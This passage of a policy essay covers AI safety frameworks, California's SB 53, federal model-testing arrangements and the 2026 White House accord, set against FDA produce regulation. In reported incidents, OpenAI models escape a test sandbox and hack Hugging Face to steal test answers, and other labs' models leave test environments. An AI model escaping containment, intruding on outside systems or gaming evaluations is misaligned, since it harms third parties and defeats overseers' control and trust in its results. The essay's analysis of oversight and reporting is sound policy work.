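The FDA predicted that the rule would significantly benefit public health. Most of the nine retailers told the Cornell researchers that it wouldn't make the produce they sold much safer. Both predictions could be right, because the retailers' suppliers already followed many of the required practices, and the retailers expected the rule to matter most for farms that had never had an audit.

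Outbreak totals offer little help in deciding, because any comparison of illness before and after the rule would depend heavily on whether it included the summer of 2026. Henderson reports in *Cyclospora Outbreak Linked to Taylor Farms Lettuce Ends with Nearly 13,000 Illnesses* that Cyclospora from Mexican lettuce made 12,883 people ill in 21 states that summer and killed two. The 2008 Salmonella outbreak caused about one-ninth as many illnesses.

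The outbreak also doesn't prove that the rule's requirements were inadequate, because the problem may have been partly one of enforcement. A farm linked to the outbreak had gone seven years without an FDA inspection, and the agency's foreign inspections fell in 2025 amid layoffs (CBS News, 2026, *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years*). FDA inspectors found the parasite in water at the processing plant and in a drainage ditch on a grower's land (Beach, 2026, *FDA announces plan to address Cyclospora on fresh produce*). Taylor Farms disputed its role in August (Beach, 2026, *Taylor Farms says it's not responsible for Cyclospora outbreak*), though health authorities had also traced a 2013 outbreak to the same Mexican facility. The FDA now plans more outreach on the rule and more checks on importers before the 2027 growing season.

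Counting the victims is difficult. Many people with Cyclospora recover without seeing a doctor or taking a test, and it can take six weeks to determine whether a patient belongs to an outbreak. An early chart in CDC's *When People Got Sick* (2026) showed 1,947 cases, less than a sixth of the final number. Better testing can also make illness appear to rise when it hasn't.

Investigators then have to identify the food and the farm. When the lettuce outbreak ended in September, the FDA was still investigating four other Cyclospora outbreaks without knowing which food had caused them. A separate federal rule would require companies to keep better records of where certain foods came from and where they went, but the government has delayed it. The Safe Food Coalition asked Congress to undo the delay (Beach, 2026, *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*).

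The rule's staggered deadlines might have allowed a fairer test, but outbreaks traced to a single farm are too rare. Researchers would have to compare farms just above and below $500,000 in sales during the year when only the larger ones had to comply, and they would need to know which farm caused each illness and how much it sold. Data on the largest farms would be even less useful, because most of them already had private audits before the rule applied to them.

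## AI developers' safety frameworks and the California law that enforces them

The FDA took 17 years to turn its 1998 produce guidance into a binding regulation. California made AI safety frameworks legally enforceable two years after the first company published one. But the FDA wrote its own requirements for water, hygiene and equipment, whereas California mostly requires each large AI developer to follow a policy the developer wrote. How much the law protects people therefore depends heavily on what the companies have promised, and they have rewritten their promises several times.

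### The first policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined the lower levels in detail but left the higher ones mostly undefined, because it couldn't yet say what such powerful models would require.

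Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped rivals would introduce policies similar to its own, which might then become industry standards or inform laws. OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organized. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The commitments were voluntary, and no government was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

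Outsiders have tried to check an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House starting in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) broke these into specific items and scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

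These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about how would get no credit. Still, the public had no better way to find out whether the companies were keeping their commitments.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer that keeps a promise to stop could lose its lead over its rivals, so this commitment is a good one to track from version to version. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model until safeguards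 kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with narrower ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out two situations in which the company promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

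If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

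Neither promise applies in a close race where some competitors are careless or where Anthropic can't tell how careful they are, which may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic warns that it often won't have the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It said that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the world might be less safe, because the most careless companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had also expected clearer evidence of danger. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results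 were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for a single company to implement alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which considers security against the most capable government hackers "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed such safeguards, but they were not.

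These are serious reasons, but many people had understood the promise as unconditional. An Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

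Anthropic had also loosened the policy in smaller ways. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it dropped the requirement that they protect against sophisticated insiders, because it didn't think the risks from its models warranted that protection.

The 2026 rewrite weakened Anthropic's commitment to avoiding risks but required the company to disclose more about them. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. In February, none of Anthropic's models required such a review.

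### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the new version as having stronger requirements for reducing risk. A reviewer at ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it clearer than the old one and better on the danger that a model used inside the company might act against its developer. But the reviewer noted that OpenAI didn't specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

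In that version, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached its Critical threshold until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In July 2026 people began to ask whether the promise applied, after two OpenAI models broke out of their isolated test environment during an internal test of hacking ability. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

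A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models met this definition on a plain reading. But he also told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, that the wording left room for dispute because the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, but said it was conducting a review and would publish a technical report.

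On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a different model, GPT-6 Astra, which it later rated Critical. By August 18, it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework again.

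The pause is some evidence that a voluntary framework can slow a developer down. But OpenAI had just had a very public security failure and might have paused even without a framework.

### What SB 53 requires

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual independent audits, a way to shut a model down completely, and safety protocols before training began. SB 53 left out all of these requirements, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum. Legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the tech industry, Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025 and said it "does a little, not enough," according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

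Most of the law took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

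*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, protection of model weights, and risks from models that the company uses internally. The developer must also describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". But legislators let companies decide what to do about each subject. For instance, a developer must describe its approach to outside evaluators but doesn't have to hire any.

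When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

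A large developer that breaks these rules, or fails to comply with its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack would have to rely on other laws, such as negligence law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties, including reporting incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

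### A promised test, skipped or deleted

A large developer might write in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model for two weeks before release, then release a model without the test after a competitor announces a launch. It would have failed to comply with its framework, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million. If the developer also claimed in its release report that the biologists did the test, it would probably have made a false statement as well, and could owe up to another $1 million. One million dollars is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and the largest developers would hardly notice it.

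The law doesn't require inspections, so the attorney general would most likely learn of a violation from an employee. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against staff who work on safety risks and report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also let those staff report problems anonymously within the company, and must give them monthly updates on any investigation.

SB 53 allows the developer to delete the promise before it releases the model. Under the law's text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification". It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the law doesn't set a standard for the justification. The developer could write that a competitor was about to launch, release the same untested model, and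 still comply with the law.

Within those 30 days, a developer might also change its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the change nearly a month later. The attorney general could argue that the published version was still binding on Tuesday, but the law's text doesn't clearly settle this.

The difference between skipping the test and deleting it still matters, because a developer that deletes a promise has to do so publicly and give a reason. Journalists, customers and its own staff can then object, as many people did when Anthropic changed its promise to pause.

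### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was the first model it was treating as High risk for cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but couldn't rule it out.

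The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken the law. The group read the Preparedness Framework as requiring special safeguards against any model with High cybersecurity risk deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. It said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

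OpenAI's defense has some weaknesses. The company published the clarification with the model, so anyone who had read only the framework would not have known about it. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range independence and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models reportedly spent days hacking Hugging Face on their own, Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

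### The incident that nobody had to report

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), though the attack looked like the sort of event a state would want to hear about.

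Legal researchers Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) why the attack might fall outside the law. Most of the law's incident categories apply only after someone has been seriously harmed, such as when a stolen model leads to an injury. The remaining category requires no injury, but the model must have used deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

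Each part of that definition is open to argument. The models escaped their test environment, but may not have tried to hide it. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability but hadn't designed the test to make them attack a real company. The researchers thought an increased risk of catastrophe would be the hardest part to establish, since the attack caused limited financial damage and injured nobody.

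Arnold and Llerena argue that the definition is backward, because officials often need a report to find out whether an incident was serious. They would include loss of control even when it causes no harm. The reports might not contain much either, since a developer has to give only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack because both companies disclosed it voluntarily. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original one.

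Another part of the reporting rules could turn federal guidance into a binding requirement. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, an option the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor calls a potential safe harbor. Once a developer makes that choice, failing to meet the federal standard violates California law, even if the federal government published the standard only as advice.

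### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. According to FPF, the version the legislature passed would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

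Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which also covers safety frameworks and incident reports. All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so the arguments about whether California's law covered the Hugging Face attack also apply to the other two states' laws.

The European Union has much greater powers than California. Its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this, including by adopting a safety framework. Developers that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in annual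 revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Supporters of SB 53 argue that nobody knows enough yet to write detailed rules. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 relies on the companies' expertise while producing evidence for later laws. The FDA's experience with irrigation water gives this argument some support, since the agency set numerical limits, postponed them and finally dropped them.

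The law also makes a published promise more believable. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment, but now it risks a lawsuit. A safety team that wants to delay a release to run a promised test can tell executives that skipping the test would be illegal. This should help careful companies most, because a careless competitor can no longer make the same promise and ignore it without legal risk.

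However, the law may also discourage companies from making precise promises. If a developer promises two weeks of testing by outside biologists, the attorney general can prove a violation using dates and emails, but proving that it broke a promise of "appropriate" testing would be very difficult. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to recommend the vaguer wording. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's own unclear wording became part of its defense.

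ARI adds that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Johnston, who accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, also thinks the law requires very little. In his view, a company can choose any safety plan and change it as needed, so long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

The evidence so far doesn't show that the law has made frameworks vaguer. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it didn't mention the law among its reasons. It also stopped listing specific safeguards for future models and began asking for strong arguments that a model is safe. It found the lists too rigid, though it acknowledged that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good argument. The switch to arguments would make a broken promise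 harder to prove, whatever Anthropic's motive.

Companies have also begun to separate their legal obligations from their broader promises. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond what the law required.

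Companies have good reasons to do this. A company may be willing to promise more if it doesn't risk a penalty whenever it falls short, and the law uses its own definition of catastrophic risk. But it could also mean that California can't enforce the strictest promises. The attorney general might respond that SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, not its title, and that the voluntary documents contain the same kind of procedures. The ban on misleading statements might also cover the voluntary documents, since it applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

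Singer and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces in implementing the law. The state has few formal means of demanding more detail. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general update the law's main definitions by regulation, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to them. Requiring more precise promises would probably take another statute. The attorney general could publish guidance on what a good framework contains, but developers would be free to ignore it.

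## The federal testing framework and the White House accord of 2026

California can penalize large developers for breaking their own safety policies, but it lets them decide how to test their models. In 2026 the Trump administration reached two arrangements with the biggest developers that add outside scrutiny. Under the first, federal agencies test the most capable models before release, and under the second, six companies promised to hire external auditors. Both are formally voluntary, but within four weeks of announcing the first, officials had forced one developer to withdraw two new models and persuaded another to limit a launch.

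### Up to thirty days with the government

President Donald Trump announced the testing arrangement in Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Officials had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), outlines it. A developer can ask the government whether a model in progress is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, and the two sides can choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. A partner such as an electricity company might use it to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does.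 Those 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

Trump added that nothing in this section of the order authorizes a mandatory license or any other required permission to release a model.

The order's threshold is based only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but wasn't unusually good at hacking would apparently not meet it, although the companies' own frameworks cover both dangers.

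The threshold is also secret, whereas California's law uses a published amount of computing power. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that a developer can plan its training to stay just under a computing threshold, or make a model more capable afterward with methods that need little computing. A test of what the model can do measures the danger more directly. But a developer who doesn't know the threshold has to ask the government whether a model exceeds it.

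The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 under publicly announced agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how the June order moved the main decision from this civilian office to the NSA. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

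An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Trump had invited technology executives to the Oval Office to watch him sign it, but canceled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry. Opponents said publicly that the reviews would slow American companies in the race with China. Some also feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement, and the disclaimer in the final order was meant to reassure them.

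OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order. Tillipman, who writes about government contracts, suggests they expected to help write the terms and that supporting a voluntary system was their best argument against a mandatory one. They also wanted to sell to the government.

### How Anthropic lost its newest models for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software.

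At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

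The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if the results are right, the government took Fable away for something that customers could still do with other models.

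Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also published a list of commitments to the government, including early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Some of this work had begun before the controls, and Anthropic didn't describe the commitments as a condition for ending them. But Anthropic had just lost its best products for 18 days, so it was in a poor position to refuse.

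The episode also led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google to begin drafting another voluntary standard, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In Anthropic's proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they can't get from existing tools, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use, and is easy to find. The Amazon jailbreak would presumably score low on the first of these, if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic hopes the scale will help form the basis of rules for the whole industry. If officials adopt it, the companies will have helped write the test for when the government should act against their models. A common test could also make it harder for officials to remove a model for a trivial reason.

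### The government's reasons and its legal authority

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the ban before a House committee in July. He said the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the action "wasn't based on a phone call". No other department had formally reviewed the letter, and Kessler said none had to, according to S&P Global (2026).

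Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a somewhat different account when the controls ended. Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that he said officials had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", which in export control usually means the danger that a product will reach someone who isn't supposed to have it. A developer would struggle to learn from these explanations what to do differently next time.

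Commerce's legal authority was also doubtful. The bureau can privately notify a company that it needs a license to export a particular product, and normally does so to keep technology from dangerous users abroad. Here it cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but its letter covered foreigners from every country.

A harder question is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and receives an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreign national controlled source code can count as an export, even in the United States. But a Fable user never sees the model's code or weights. The bureau previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and cloud customers also use a system without receiving it.

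Commerce could reply that foreign companies copy American models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the export rules already exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the ban in federal court on June 23. Anthropic complied with the letter but publicly disagreed with it. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

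### GPT-5.6 and the argument that release now needs a license

OpenAI spent about a month showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government before the planned release. Two White House offices then asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had made such a request of an American AI company before a release.

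On June 26 OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had thought it might need to release the model in stages, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners. OpenAI described this more mildly, writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government and that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

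Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, which had published his longer case for this view in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a license, but argues that OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional two weeks after Commerce had pulled Anthropic's models from the market. The government then decided who could use GPT-5.6 early and when everyone else could have it, much as a licensing agency would.

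The argument depends partly on OpenAI's motives, which outsiders can only guess at. OpenAI was already showing the model to officials before the Anthropic ban and might have agreed to a limited launch anyway. Both episodes took place before the framework was finished, so officials may have been improvising. But the request clearly changed what OpenAI did, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the company had been planning an open launch.

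Kessler provided better evidence for Conner's view at the July hearing, where Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the June order. Given that answer, a developer's lawyers would probably advise it to treat the voluntary 30 days as compulsory.

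Conner calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the order's disclaimer. The legal conflict is less clear. Trump disclaimed a licensing requirement only under the section that set up the testing framework, and elsewhere in the order he preserved agencies' existing powers. Commerce used one of those powers, or at least claimed to. The disclaimer was narrower than the companies may have assumed, because it protected them from a new licensing system but not from new uses of existing law.

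The order's critics disagree about what should replace it. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that Trump created the right structure but should have made it mandatory. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the order relies on broad presidential discretion and avoids normal rulemaking and accountability. A statute could answer both complaints. Conner also wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided the government must disclose its decision and the company can challenge it in court. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

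The administration's best argument is probably speed, since Anthropic had revealed Mythos's hacking abilities only in April and a law might have taken years. Kessler expects the government to write more rules on releases, but he told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### A framework that the public can't read

The White House says it completed the framework on August 1 but has described it only in general terms. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, sued on September 1 to get it. The group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the framework rests on (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re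 Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Which models it covered and who had access to it were still open questions in mid-October, according to Conner. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The FDA, by contrast, had consulted growers in public before it issued its 1998 guide.

There are good reasons to keep part of a hacking test secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn something from the questions. Tillipman accepts this but thinks the secrecy goes too far. She wants CAISI to publish a common method and approve outside assessors to apply it, with the NSA supplying classified details in an annex. The order gives developers no right to go to court if they think the NSA director has misjudged their model.

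The secrecy probably hurts smaller developers most. Trump told officials to design the framework with AI developers, and Anthropic spent about ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind the June order. A startup outside those talks may not know how much access it would have to give, or how officials choose the partners who get a model first. If those partners include its competitors' customers, an extra month could cost it sales. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, and that nobody outside would know why. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all of them equally.

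### The government as a customer

Supermarkets made the FDA's advice binding by refusing to buy from growers who ignored it. The federal government can do the same with its own testing framework, because it is a large buyer of AI.

Tillipman explains how this could happen without an official decision to make the framework compulsory. Two companies might bid to supply an AI system to a federal agency, but only one's model has been through government testing. The agency's staff can't measure a model's hacking ability themselves, so they give the tested one a better rating. The company that lost will volunteer for testing before the next contract. Once most bidders have done so, the agency can require testing without losing many suppliers.

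Something similar happened with cloud computing. The White House budget office issued guidance on how agencies should approve the security of cloud services. The resulting program, FedRAMP, soon became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. The comparison may not fully hold, because cloud security is easier to specify than the dangers of a new AI model.

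Federal requirements can also affect companies that never sign a government contract. A consulting firm that builds an agency's software on another company's AI model may have to certify that the whole system meets the contract's terms, and false certification can lead to heavy penalties. The firm therefore has good reason to impose the same terms on the model's developer, much as produce suppliers passed audit requirements on to farms.

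AI developers had already seen the administration, after a contract dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026, declare the company a supply chain risk and tell the whole government to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures.

### Four layers of control and no penalty

On September 29, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had gotten out of test environments, and in some cases into other organizations' systems.

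The accord fits on a single page apart from the signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. First, a company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. These should cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, which makes the accord broader than the June order. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

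The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signatories left open the possibility of the measures later becoming law.

Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed that the public must be able to trust the technology to work as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Basu describes the accord as self-regulation adopted in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

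The accord may still have some effect. A board member who receives an auditor's warning will find it harder to claim later that nobody knew about a problem. A company that advertises audits it never carries out could also face legal action for deception.

### What the December deadlines leave open

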